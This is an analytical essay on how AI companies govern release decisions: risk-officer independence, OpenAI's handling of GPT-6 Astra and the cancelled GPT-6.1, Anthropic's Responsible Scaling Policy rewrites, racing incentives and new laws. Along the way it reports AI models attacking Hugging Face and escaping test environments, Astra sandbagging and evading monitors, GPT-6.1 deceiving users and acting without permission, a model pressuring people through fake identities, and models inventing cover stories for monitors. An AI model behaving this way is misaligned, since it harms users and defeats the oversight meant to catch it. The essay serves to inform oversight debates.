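Vincent Aebi, Gabriele Sabato and Markus Schmid found in 2012 that banks had better share returns and returns on equity during the crisis when their chief risk officer reported directly to the board rather than to the chief executive or someone else. The same doubt about culture applies, but this finding is more relevant to AI companies because it suggests that a senior risk officer is more useful when the chief executive isn't the officer's boss.

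### Will a reviewer ever refuse?

One objection to most of these arrangements is that people rarely refuse the person who appointed them. OpenAI's leaders appoint members of the Safety Advisory Group to one-year terms and decide who serves again, so a member who delays an important launch may not be reappointed. The chief executive can also appoint people who already tend to agree with him, so nobody has to pressure them later.

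In one example from banking, Lehman Brothers' chief risk officer, Madelyn Antoncic, warned against taking on too much risk, according to the commission that investigated the 2008 crisis for Congress. Lehman moved her to a job dealing with government regulators before it collapsed in September 2008. She had a senior title, but the executives she was supposed to restrain controlled her job.

The usual reply is that the power to refuse a release can influence a company even if it is never used. Managers who expect a refusal will finish the tests first, leaving the reviewer nothing to refuse. A record with no refusals could therefore mean either that the reviewer is powerless or that everyone takes the reviewer seriously.

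A hypothetical example shows when the reply works. Suppose finishing the tests delays a product manager by one week, while a refusal just before launch is as bad for the manager as a five-week delay. The manager will finish the tests if the chance of refusal is above 20%. Suppose the manager also thinks the review committee is equally likely to be strict, and refuse half of all rushed launches, or lenient, and refuse none. The manager then estimates a 25% chance of refusal and finishes the tests, so the committee doesn't have to refuse the launch.

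Suppose another team rushes a launch to keep up with a competitor, and the committee approves it. A strict committee would approve such a launch half the time, and a lenient one always would. The manager should now put the chance that the committee is strict at one in three, which lowers the chance of refusal to about 17% and makes rushing the better choice. After five such approvals, the chance that the committee is strict would be about 3%.

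So the reply is sound, but a single approval under pressure can be enough to end the threat, and others in the company will learn from the case. If Kokotajlo's account of the India test is right, Microsoft's product teams learned that they could skip the joint board and get its approval afterwards.

The reply is also much stronger for a committee like OpenAI's, which the company's executives don't appoint, than for a group they reappoint every year. Managers have to believe that the reviewer would refuse a release and accept the consequences. Kolter testified that the committee's requests for more information had often delayed a model without a formal order, which is roughly what we should expect if managers find the threat of refusal credible.

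If companies published a short log after each major release, outsiders could tell whether a reviewer can credibly threaten to stop one. The log would record the date the reviewer received the final results, any further evidence the reviewer requested, and whether the launch date moved. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to use the first annual report that the attorneys general require to disclose when and how its committee has used its authority.

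## When have safety findings delayed a model?

Until 2026, outsiders had few chances to see whether AI companies would hold back a model they wanted to sell. That year, OpenAI slowed work on GPT-6 Astra and cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the general public.

A delay shows that a safeguard worked if the company waited because its own tests found a danger. If it waited because of a security incident or angry politicians, the same tests might not have delayed the model on their own. A company that waits when doing so does little harm to its business may also not wait when a rival is about to launch.

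### Astra's four weeks

OpenAI described the Astra case in a series of posts, so most of the dates are clear.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|
| From July | Stopped research runs in which models could execute code or use the internet; paused some training for two weeks | Its models had attacked Hugging Face during testing |
| 6–7 August | Announced that Astra might have "Critical" cyber capability; paused work on Astra that fell short of new security rules | Internal tests and expert assessments |
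| 18 August | Disclosed the two-week pause, with its largest planned training run still on hold | The attack and the test results |
| 28 August | Restarted a large training run | It had put new safety and security requirements in place |
| 1 September | Confirmed the Critical rating and judged the safeguards good enough for release | Further tests |
| 3 September | Released Astra with its system card | |

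The tests behind the August announcement took only a few days. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) dates the conclusion to the night of 6 August. A model counts as Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a broad goal. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol one level lower, at High.

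A few days of testing can be enough to find a danger, but not to rule one out. OpenAI's position on 7 August was that it could not rule out the Critical level, so it tightened security, much as the hypothetical team's test plan would require after an inconclusive result. It had taken similar steps in June 2025, when its models approached the High level for biology.

By 1 September OpenAI had stronger evidence. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra did much better there than GPT-5.6 Sol while using far fewer tokens, and it found two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led assessments, it also broke through the defences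 of a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. A team with a week to go before launch would probably have stopped at ExploitBench, and in this case it would have reached the same rating on much weaker evidence.

OpenAI changed several things before the release:

- It trained Astra to refuse harmful requests more reliably. On a set of prompts designed to get around such refusals, Astra refused 91.5%, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.
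- It added automatic monitoring of Astra's reasoning and actions, which can stop a customer's task.
- It limited the most advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers, with wider access for defenders to follow.
- It tested whether Astra would attack nearby security systems instead of doing a very hard assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 56% of these tests and Astra in none.

The last result is less reassuring than it looks. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a warning to the system card that observing no failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable across settings.

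It isn't clear who at OpenAI made these decisions. The posts use "we" throughout and don't name an officer or committee. OpenAI hasn't disclosed what its Safety Advisory Group recommended or whether the board's committee took part.

### Was it the tests or the attack?

OpenAI's post of 18 August, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), attributes the slowdown to both the attack on Hugging Face and the early evidence about Astra. The later posts make it possible to separate the two causes.

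The two-week pause was a response to the attack and affected reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. OpenAI said on 1 September that it had paused this training after the attack to strengthen the systems in which models train. The system card also places the attack first, with the concern about Astra's rating "soon after".

Because of the tests, OpenAI paused work on Astra that didn't meet the new security requirements, monitored every use of the model with tools, and delayed parts of its development and release. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company's framework required it to slow development until it had the right safeguards. Since April 2025, OpenAI has required safeguards during the development of any Critical model, even if it doesn't plan to release the model.

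The tests would therefore probably have delayed Astra even without the attack. But OpenAI might have accepted weaker safeguards, because it learned from the attack how its containment could fail. It admits that its earlier monitoring had not covered every training run and test in which models used tools.

The tests did not prevent the attack on Hugging Face, and the rule for Critical models couldn't have helped. Astra, the first model that OpenAI rated Critical, wasn't involved, so the models that carried out the attack were below the level at which the framework required extra protection during development. Any safeguard that depends on a measured threshold has this weakness, because a model below the threshold can still do damage if the company tests it with its usual protections switched off. In *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk*, Constantin (2026) counted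 at least three escapes from OpenAI's test environments in three weeks, all with safeguards deliberately lowered.

Outside pressure was also growing. An article posted by Rep. Lieu's office (2026) on 10 August describes a wave of security incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, and a push in Congress for an "AI Kill Switch" bill. Political pressure may have made OpenAI quicker to publish Astra's test scores and less willing to assume the model was safe when the evidence was unclear, though it can't have produced the scores themselves. The public record doesn't show how much of OpenAI's response came from this pressure and how much from ordinary caution.

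### What the delay cost

OpenAI wrote that its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". The only figure it gave was for monitoring, which uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors, though this varies a lot between tasks. OpenAI also expected the new safeguards to interrupt some of its customers' legitimate work.

Under one new rule, the monitoring system alerts several teams when it detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. The rule is designed to make pausing the default even though it disrupts work, whereas in a rushed launch the default is usually to go ahead with the release.

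The cost in lost sales is much harder to estimate, because OpenAI had not missed a public launch date. Astra came out 19 weekdays after the 7 August announcement, and the EU Code's example of an appropriate evaluation window is about as long. OpenAI would have needed some of that time anyway. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) notes that Anthropic, Meta and Google also announced updates to their leading models that week, so OpenAI doesn't seem to have fallen far behind. Restarting the large training run on 28 August mattered less for this launch, because the runs that OpenAI had held back longest were for future versions of Astra.

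A Critical rating is probably good advertising for a model's abilities, but that doesn't explain why OpenAI would stop its own research runs.

One worrying result didn't delay Astra's release. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. It could deliberately do badly on a test without the monitors noticing, and it sometimes evaded OpenAI's internal monitors when told to carry out sabotage. OpenAI argued that these results came largely from tests that instructed the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra broke fewer safety restrictions overall. This is a reasonable argument about Astra's ordinary behaviour, but it is less reassuring for capability evaluations, which depend on the model trying its best.

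### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, 25 days after Astra's release, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the next version. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), in The Wall Street Journal, reported that the company had been aiming to release it in ChatGPT and Codex, its coding product, in October. GPT-6.1 Astra was better than earlier models at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help.

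Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Journal that the model had become worse in two ways. It was more deceptive and wasn't always honest with users about what it had or hadn't done. It also exceeded its instructions by going ahead without asking permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools when that might be unsafe. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) quotes OpenAI's summary that the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

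The immediate cause of the cancellation was internal testing, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Cancels New Model Release Over Safety Concerns* (2026), an AFP report. The decision to cancel is more impressive because the news came one day before OpenAI's annual developer conference, when a company would normally want to talk about a better model.

The summer's incidents probably still played a part. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI raised its standards for aligned behaviour and wrote new tests of whether models stay within their instructions, one of the things GPT-6.1 did badly. The same model might well have faced easier tests a year earlier. The link is an inference, because OpenAI hasn't published the model's scores or identified the tests it failed.

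Outside pressure is a weaker explanation for the cancellation. BBC's *OpenAI Scraps Rollout of New Model over Safety Concerns* (2026) appeared alongside a statement by Senator Chris Van Hollen welcoming the decision. He had asked OpenAI to reconsider releasing GPT-6 Astra and was still waiting for answers. But OpenAI kept Astra on sale and launched its "dots" agents on it the day after confirming the cancellation.

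The launch of dots also shows that OpenAI had something to release other than GPT-6.1. Its next Astra model came out on 17 November, the date of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). If GPT-6.1 would have launched in October, customers waited two and a half to seven weeks longer for an improvement. OpenAI also lost whatever it had spent preparing GPT-6.1 for release, though it may have reused much of the work. The October date seems to have been an internal target, which is easier to abandon than a public promise.

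GPT-6.1 is the best public example of a developer giving up a planned release because of a safety test. It is less useful as evidence of how a developer would respond to dangerous capabilities, because the faults that stopped the release also made the product worse. A business doesn't want a coding agent that lies about whether it ran the tests or takes unauthorized actions, so commercial and safety staff could have opposed the launch for different reasons. It would be harder for the company to hold back a model that worked well for every customer but could also help a novice make a weapon.

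OpenAI's two decisions fit this distinction. After finding that Astra was dangerously capable, OpenAI added safeguards and released it within a month, but it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 after finding that the model was badly behaved. One technical reason for the difference is that filters and restricted access can limit what strangers do with a capable model but work poorly against a model that misleads its own users.

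### Mythos Preview and other limited releases

In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected organizations that could use it to find and repair flaws in important software, but didn't offer it to the general public, mainly because of the model's skill at hacking. AISI's results on its simulated networks support that judgement.

A capability finding therefore led to the restriction, but no formal safeguard required it. Anthropic wrote in the model's system card that its Responsible Scaling Policy had not made the restriction necessary. The company deserves credit for going further than its own rules, but a different chief executive, or the same one with less funding, might have decided otherwise, and the rules would have allowed it.

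Anthropic gave up general sales of its most capable model at the time, though its partners could still use it. The amount of revenue it lost is not public. Limiting the number of customers makes misuse by strangers less likely but does little about the risk from the model's own conduct. According to the article from Lieu's office, AISI later found that a Mythos model had used fake online identities to pressure people into accepting harmful code.

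By August, both companies were releasing some models to selected partners first, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). A company can accept a partial release more easily than a delay, because it brings in some income and lets the company announce the model on time. Partial releases help evaluators only if someone uses the extra weeks before the wider release to test the model.

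In an earlier case, in July 2025, Sam Altman postponed OpenAI's planned open-weight model, one whose files anybody could download, to allow more safety testing, though no alarming result had prompted the delay. The Hans India's *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI’s Open-Source Model Over Safety* quotes the reason: "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back". OpenAI released the model in early August 2025, less than four weeks later. This is closer to what a minimum evaluation window is supposed to achieve than anything in the Astra case, because the company moved a launch to finish its tests before it knew the results. The release was one OpenAI could never undo, and the company had planned to give the model away.

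Google DeepMind has no comparable public case.

### What employees told Axios

In November 2026, Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported for Axios that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their employers could safely release their most powerful internal models. More than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the companies described these models as difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Researchers and employees with direct knowledge told Axios they feared executives would choose profit over safety.

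OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might slow down or hold back even at a cost. Anthropic also disclosed that it had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to improve security.

The story drew on two dozen sources, which is a large number but not a survey, and some of them worked outside the two companies. "Many employees" could mean a tenth of the research staff or most of it. The story also didn't identify a model that executives had released, or decided to release, against the advice of their safety staff. The story is good evidence of serious disagreement, but weaker evidence about what the companies will do.

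OpenAI's own documents support part of the account. Mills's sources described advanced models that hid their reasoning or invented a cover story for the people monitoring them. Two months earlier, OpenAI had reported that Astra was less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in its reasoning. That finding is milder than the sources' claims, and it concerns a model that OpenAI considered safe enough to sell.

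The report is encouraging in one way, because the models that alarmed employees were still unreleased, so someone was holding them back or at least hadn't finished deciding. The cancellation of GPT-6.1 makes OpenAI's reply more believable than it would have been a year earlier, and the Mythos restriction does the same for Anthropic's. But neither company committed to a specific result that would stop a release, and the phrase "may slow down" is compatible with almost any decision.

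Anthropic's point about internal models is also correct, as the attack on Hugging Face showed. Postponing a launch protects the public from misuse, but not from mistakes the model makes while the company tests and uses it.

### The delays and overrides that nobody hears about

The number of these cases is not good evidence that companies usually listen to their safety staff. The public learns about a decision only when someone has a reason to talk about it, and companies have much more reason to publicize a delay for safety than a rushed release.

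Suppose, with invented numbers, that evaluators bring a serious finding to executives shortly before each of 20 launches. The executives delay ten of the launches and overrule the evaluators on the other ten. If four of the delays and one of the overrides become public, it will look to outsiders as if the company acted responsibly 80% of the time, when it did so only 50% of the time.

Companies keep some delays quiet too, perhaps because investors and customers dislike them. Anthropic mentioned its training delay in a reply to a reporter. Zico Kolter's testimony revealed the two delays that OpenAI's board committee requested. If most delays never become public, the companies are more careful than they look, so the public record could be biased in either direction. Overrides are probably harder to discover, since the people who know about them risk their jobs by speaking. Microsoft tested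 GPT-4 in India without approval in late 2022, and the public learned of it in June 2024.

All the delays in 2026 began with a result that was hard to ignore, such as a perfect score on a hacking test or a model that misled its users. A hurried team can miss a problem entirely, which leaves executives with no warning to obey or overrule. A list of delayed models can't show how often that happens.

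A log published after each major release would help, but it would have missed GPT-6.1, which had no release. A better record would start when a company first sets a target date for a model and end when the company releases or abandons it. Outsiders could then compare launches whose dates changed with those that stayed on schedule, and see how much testing the evaluators had finished in each case.

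## What happens when a company can rewrite its own safeguards?

AI companies wrote most of the rules that have delayed or restricted their models, and a company can usually change its own rules. It can therefore weaken a voluntary safeguard without violating it.

In the hypothetical case from earlier, suppose the company's published policy requires the team to finish all 60 attempts on the simulated network before a release. On 27 June the attempts are unfinished. The company could launch on 30 June anyway and break its policy, or it could publish a new version on 29 June that requires only "sufficient testing" and launch the next day in compliance. After the second option, an auditor who checks whether the company followed its rules will find no violation. Anthropic promises an outside review about once a year that assesses whether it followed its procedures, not whether the outcome was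 safe.

Many amendments are improvements. Anthropic's three-month testing interval, for example, led to rushed elicitation, and keeping it would have helped nobody. Outsiders need to know whether a company changed a rule because the rule was wrong or because it was inconvenient, and this is hardest to tell just before a launch.

### A narrower standard eight days before a launch

On 14 May 2025, in version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 standard for preventing theft of a model's weights. ASL-3 was the third of the company's "AI Safety Levels", sets of safeguards that grew stricter as models became more dangerous. Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model it protected under ASL-3.

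The old standard excluded only highly sophisticated insiders compromised by a state. The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones, so Anthropic no longer had to be able to stop them. In its public log, Anthropic called this "a minor revision" to a footnote.

Anthropic gives its reasons in the change log of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). For chemical and biological weapons, the company was worried about large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and it thought this was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak, a trick that reliably defeats a model's safeguards, than through theft. For automated AI research, it was mainly worried about a model sabotaging work inside the company, which doesn't involve theft.

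The argument about sabotage is sound, but the one about weapons is weaker, because an insider who stole the weights could publish them, and then anyone could use the model without its filters. Anthropic may still have been right that few employees could do this and that the added risk was small. Its explanation doesn't make clear whether it could have met the old standard by 22 May. If it could not, the amendment let it avoid choosing between delaying the launch and breaking its promise.

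### How Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), a complete rewrite of the policy, took effect on 24 February 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards, which implied that Anthropic would pause if its safeguards weren't ready. Version 3.0 has no such general commitment.

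| Subject | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards not ready | Implied commitment to pause | Required delay only in certain situations that depend on competitors |
| Existing protections against chemical and biological misuse | Required | Still required |
| Security against theft by states | Part of the commitments for more capable models | A recommendation for the whole industry |
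| Model that can replace an entry-level AI researcher | Anthropic must show how it has reduced the risks | No longer a threshold |
| Assessment of overall risk | Separate reports on capabilities and safeguards | A Risk Report every three to six months |
| Future safety work | Broad standards, largely undefined | A public roadmap of goals that aren't binding |

Anthropic's main reason for dropping the commitment was that the danger to the world depends on what all AI developers do. If one company paused while the others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the cautious company would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation hadn't yet arisen, but thought it was likely enough to prepare for.

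Anthropic repeated its warning that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had crossed the entry-level threshold for AI research only two weeks before Version 3.0 removed that threshold. The new version kept only a much higher one, for a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one. Anthropic had published a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 even though it judged that the model was below the old threshold, so it didn't use the change to avoid that work. But it no longer had to decide whether its next model had crossed the old threshold.

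### Was the commitment ever binding?

Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea of such policies in 2023 and led the rewrite, defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post giving his own views. He wanted the policies to push companies to build protections, to try out practices that governments could later require, and to spread agreement about the risks. He wrote that getting companies to pause voluntarily had never been a core goal.

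Karnofsky's practical objection was to the next level of security. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that within two years its models would be capable enough to require protection from state-backed attackers. He saw no plausible way to build that protection in time without pausing development, potentially for years, or restricting the models so severely that the effect would be similar. He didn't think Anthropic should slow down that much on its own. He thought rules work best when the target is ambitious but achievable, and cited Anthropic's defences against jailbreaks as a partial success.

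Many readers had understood the old policy as binding. One critic reported that Anthropic employees had said so on more than a dozen occasions, comparing it to Ulysses being tied to the mast so that he couldn't steer toward the sirens. Karnofsky accepted that people could easily get this impression and that Anthropic was responsible for it. The critic replied that a company hasn't committed to pausing if it can change the commitment at any time. Another critic wrote that people had made career decisions based on the promise. Karnofsky thought this was probably partly true, but had seen few specific examples.

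The old policy's text supports Karnofsky. Williams and Freund, who analysed the rewrite for the research organization GovAI, point out that a footnote let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. But the critics have a good point about how people relied on the policy. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that many recruits joined because Anthropic was known for some responsible practice. He doesn't mention the commitment to pause, but it was one of the company's best-known promises. If a promise helps a company recruit people, withdrawing it does some harm even when a footnote allows it.

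Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first but became more positive. They thought Anthropic had three options: pause and fall behind, keep the commitment but use the footnote to escape it, or drop the commitment openly. They preferred the third, and thought the second would have rewarded arguments that Anthropic's own models added little risk. They also valued the Risk Reports, partly because these can cover models that only Anthropic's staff use. They mainly worried that Anthropic had become more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, that it still largely judged its own progress, and that other companies might weaken their promises without adding anything in return.

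Karnofsky also doubted that any leading AI company would slow down significantly on its own because of such a policy. OpenAI's slowdown over Astra six months later is evidence against his view, though the attack on Hugging Face also contributed to the slowdown.

### When a threshold is too costly to cross

Karnofsky and Anthropic had another reason for the rewrite, which is more relevant to rushed testing. If crossing a threshold would force a company to pause for a year, everyone involved has an incentive to conclude that the model hasn't crossed it. Without lying, evaluators can treat one more failure as a real lack of capability, or executives can accept a borderline result without asking for another week of tests. A strict rule can thus bias the measurements. A short evaluation window makes this worse, since hurried tests already tend to produce low scores.

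Two companies have nevertheless declared that they might have crossed a threshold with burdensome requirements. Anthropic applied ASL-3 to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. Karnofsky wrote that nine months later, the company still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high. OpenAI declared that Astra might be at the Critical level before the company was sure.

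In both cases the company could meet the requirements within weeks, which fits Karnofsky's view that achievable targets work best. Each company also had some control over the requirements. Anthropic had just narrowed its security standard. OpenAI's 2025 framework required safeguards for a Critical model, but according to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary from that year, it hadn't yet specified them. OpenAI could therefore judge what was adequate when the time came. Neither case shows what a company would do if a declaration meant stopping for a year.

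Reducing the consequences of crossing a threshold is one way to get a company to report a crossing honestly, but a threshold with no consequences doesn't protect anyone. A company could instead let someone who wouldn't face those consequences, such as an outside evaluator, decide whether the model has crossed the threshold. That would reduce the incentive to find a low score without weakening the rule.

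### Promises that depend on competitors

OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies both include clauses about what their rivals do. OpenAI added its clause in April 2025, in the first revision of its framework since 2023. *Preparedness Framework v2* lets OpenAI reduce its required safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The table compares this clause with Anthropic's.

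| Policy | Situation | What the company may or must do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 to February 2026 | A rival passes a danger threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | It may lower its own safeguards |
| OpenAI, since April 2025 | A rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | It may lower its requirements if it confirms the facts, announces the change, judges that the change doesn't meaningfully add to the risk, and stays more protective than the rival |
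| Anthropic, since February 2026 | Anthropic has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and no rival is close | It must delay until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained |
| Anthropic, since February 2026 | Every rival with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | It must match their overall protection, and delay until it does |
| Anthropic, since February 2026 | A rival adopts a better safeguard at a similar or lower cost | It must try hard to match it, but needn't delay |

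OpenAI may lower its initially high standard, whereas Anthropic now starts with a lower standard that it must sometimes raise. OpenAI's clause has the advantage of requiring the company to announce when it lowers the standard. If Anthropic decides that it has no clear lead, the delay that depends on one doesn't apply, and the clause doesn't require the company to announce this.

Anthropic's delay clauses also don't cover the most likely kind of race, in which several companies are close together and at least one is careless. If five rivals each have an independent 80% chance of having strong safeguards, the chance that all five do is only 33% (0.8⁵), and Anthropic would also need strong evidence about each one. The clauses apply only to models that Anthropic judges highly capable, so a rushed evaluation could exempt a model from them.

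### What the companies have adopted since

Anthropic amended its policy four more times between April and July 2026, twice revising the threshold for automated AI research. The July version makes clear that Anthropic won't treat the threshold as crossed if AI is dramatically speeding up research but overall progress is steady or slowing. Anthropic also reduced the staff entitled to read fully unredacted Risk Reports from everyone with regular clearance to at least 200 people, because some information had become too sensitive. Fewer employees can therefore notice if the public version is misleading, but Anthropic must now disclose each redaction.

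The April version of the policy stated explicitly that Anthropic could pause whenever it thought this appropriate, and the current version adds that it "would strongly consider" doing so. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that in late November the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up. Amodei described Anthropic's recent steps as voluntary and hoped to formalize them, though he still considered a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable. The policy may have contributed to the pause. *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (Techkoll, 2026), an AI-written Swedish summary, cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic had activated part of the policy earlier in November.

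The pause weakens the prediction that Anthropic would hold back less often without a commitment. The pause doesn't replace the commitment, because a company can end a voluntary pause whenever it likes. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that Anthropic promised in its October roadmap to have a written policy on the pace of AI development by January 15, 2027.

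OpenAI's revision is also unfinished. On 18 August the company wrote that it "will evolve" the Preparedness Framework to cover training as well as release, but gave no date or draft. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) noted that most of the document dated from 2023. In September OpenAI rated Astra under the existing version. In November it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which describes how it isolates models during research, tests and monitors them before and during internal use, and guards against misuse after release. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a new framework by early December.

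OpenAI's practices have become stricter before its written policy has. In August, it began requiring its new monitoring for all reinforcement learning and tests with tools on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. That is better than the reverse, but OpenAI could drop a practice that isn't in the framework without amending the framework.

### Two companies with the same launch date

A simple game shows why companies make their promises depend on what their rivals do, and why this may not be enough. Suppose two companies plan to launch similar models in June, and each must choose between full testing and rushing. The table uses invented numbers for one company's payoff, which counts both profit and safety. The other company faces the same payoffs.

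| | Rival tests fully | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Company tests fully | 4 | 0 |
| Company rushes | 3 | 2 |

The company does better by matching its rival, testing if the rival tests (4 against 3) and rushing if the rival rushes (2 against 0). Both would prefer that they both test, but each has to choose before it knows what the other will do.

Let p be the company's estimate of the chance that its rival will test. Testing is worth 4p on average, and rushing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or p + 2. Testing is better only when p is above two thirds. Two companies that both prefer full testing will both rush if each is only 60% confident that the other will test, and each will get 2 instead of the 4 they would get if both tested.

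A voluntary promise can help here by raising the rival's confidence that the company won't rush. Suppose the rival would be 90% confident if the promise couldn't change. If it also sees a 30% chance that the company will amend the promise before launch and then rush, its confidence falls to 63% (0.7 × 0.9), and the rival rushes even if the company never intended to change anything.

A binding rule on both companies changes the payoffs. If each expects to lose 3 points for rushing, rushing yields 0 points when the rival tests and −1 when the rival rushes. Testing is then better in both cases, so neither company has to trust the other. The average penalty per rushed launch must exceed 2 points, so if inspectors catch only half of the rushed launches, the penalty for each one caught must exceed 4.

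The common rule also works when the incentive to rush is stronger. Suppose that rushing while the rival tests is worth 5 points instead of 3, perhaps because the first company to launch wins most of the customers. Each company then prefers to rush whatever the other does, so promising to match a rival's caution achieves nothing. The 3-point penalty still makes testing the better choice, whether the rival tests or rushes. But the rule has to cover every company whose launch could make the others rush, so a third developer outside it could restore the incentive to rush. In version 3.0, Anthropic similarly concluded that the best approach is probably for third parties to govern all the relevant developers.

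### How to make a rule harder to change

Short of a common rule, a company can limit its own power to amend. The table shows which limits exist.

| Safeguard | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Notice period | None; it must publish a new version by the day it takes effect | Announced a rewrite in August, without a date or draft |
| Board approval | Required, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust | Not mentioned in the August announcement |
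| Published redline (old text marked with the changes) | For versions 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3, but not 3.0 | None yet for the rewrite |
| No changes while a release is pending | No | No known rule, but it kept the old thresholds for Astra |

A notice period would give staff, evaluators and the public time to object. It would also help in the two-company game. If each company had to announce a weaker rule a month before using it, its rival could start testing in June without fearing a surprise. Mistakes would take longer to fix, though, so the period should apply only to changes that weaken a rule.

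Requiring board approval makes it harder for a company to change its safeguards quietly, but directors can still approve a bad amendment. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose amendments, so the directors start from a case written by the people the safeguards restrain. Approval would be a stronger check if the directors also received a written objection from someone who opposed the change.

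Redlines take little effort to produce and make small edits easy to see, such as the one in version 2.2. They are less useful for a complete rewrite because nearly every line changes. Williams and Freund found that version 3.0 had dropped radiological and nuclear risks and references to cyber operations without explaining why. For a rewrite, a company should list every old requirement and state whether it has kept, weakened or removed it. Anthropic already does something similar in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, which keeps the original wording and target date of each former goal, including one that the company completed in October, almost three months early.

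A ban on changing safeguards while a release is pending is the most direct protection against deadline pressure, and neither company is known to have one. Companies release models so often that a ban triggered by any pending release would block nearly every amendment. It would work better if it applied to each model separately. The rules in force when evaluators receive a model's first checkpoint would apply to that model until its release. The company could tighten them at any time, but a weaker rule would apply only to the next model.

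Under such a ban, Anthropic would have had to meet its old security standard for Claude Opus 4 or postpone the launch. OpenAI would have complied in its handling of Astra, because it judged the model by the existing thresholds and only added requirements. A company would still need an exception for a rule that turned out to be harmful, as Anthropic's three-month interval did. The board could grant one, as long as the company published the reason before the launch.

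## Can laws and outside audits keep the safeguards in place?

Executives can quickly change their company's safety framework, but they can't change a law. The EU and three US states now have laws on severe risks from AI models, and in September 2026 six large companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House. The table shows the situation in early December 2026.

| Instrument | In force | Maximum penalty | Who enforces it |
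|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with its Code of Practice | Duties since 2 August 2025, fines since 2 August 2026 | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | European Commission, through its AI Office |
| California's SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | $1 million per violation | State attorney general |
| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | State attorney general |
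| Illinois's SB 315 | 1 January 2027, with audits from 2028 | $3 million per violation | State attorney general |
| White House Accord | Signed 29 September 2026 | None | Nobody |

The AI Act's duties apply whether or not a developer signs the Code. Article 55 requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them by state-of-the-art methods and to assess and reduce severe risks. Following the Code is one way to show compliance, and a developer that doesn't sign has to show it another way. The Commission has had the power to fine developers for only four months, so it is too early to tell how strictly it will interpret the Code.

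According to *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), a summary by the law firm Latham & Watkins, the Illinois law largely tracks those in California and New York but adds the first compulsory outside audit of AI developers in the United States. The audit applies to developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, the same threshold California and New York use for their main duties.

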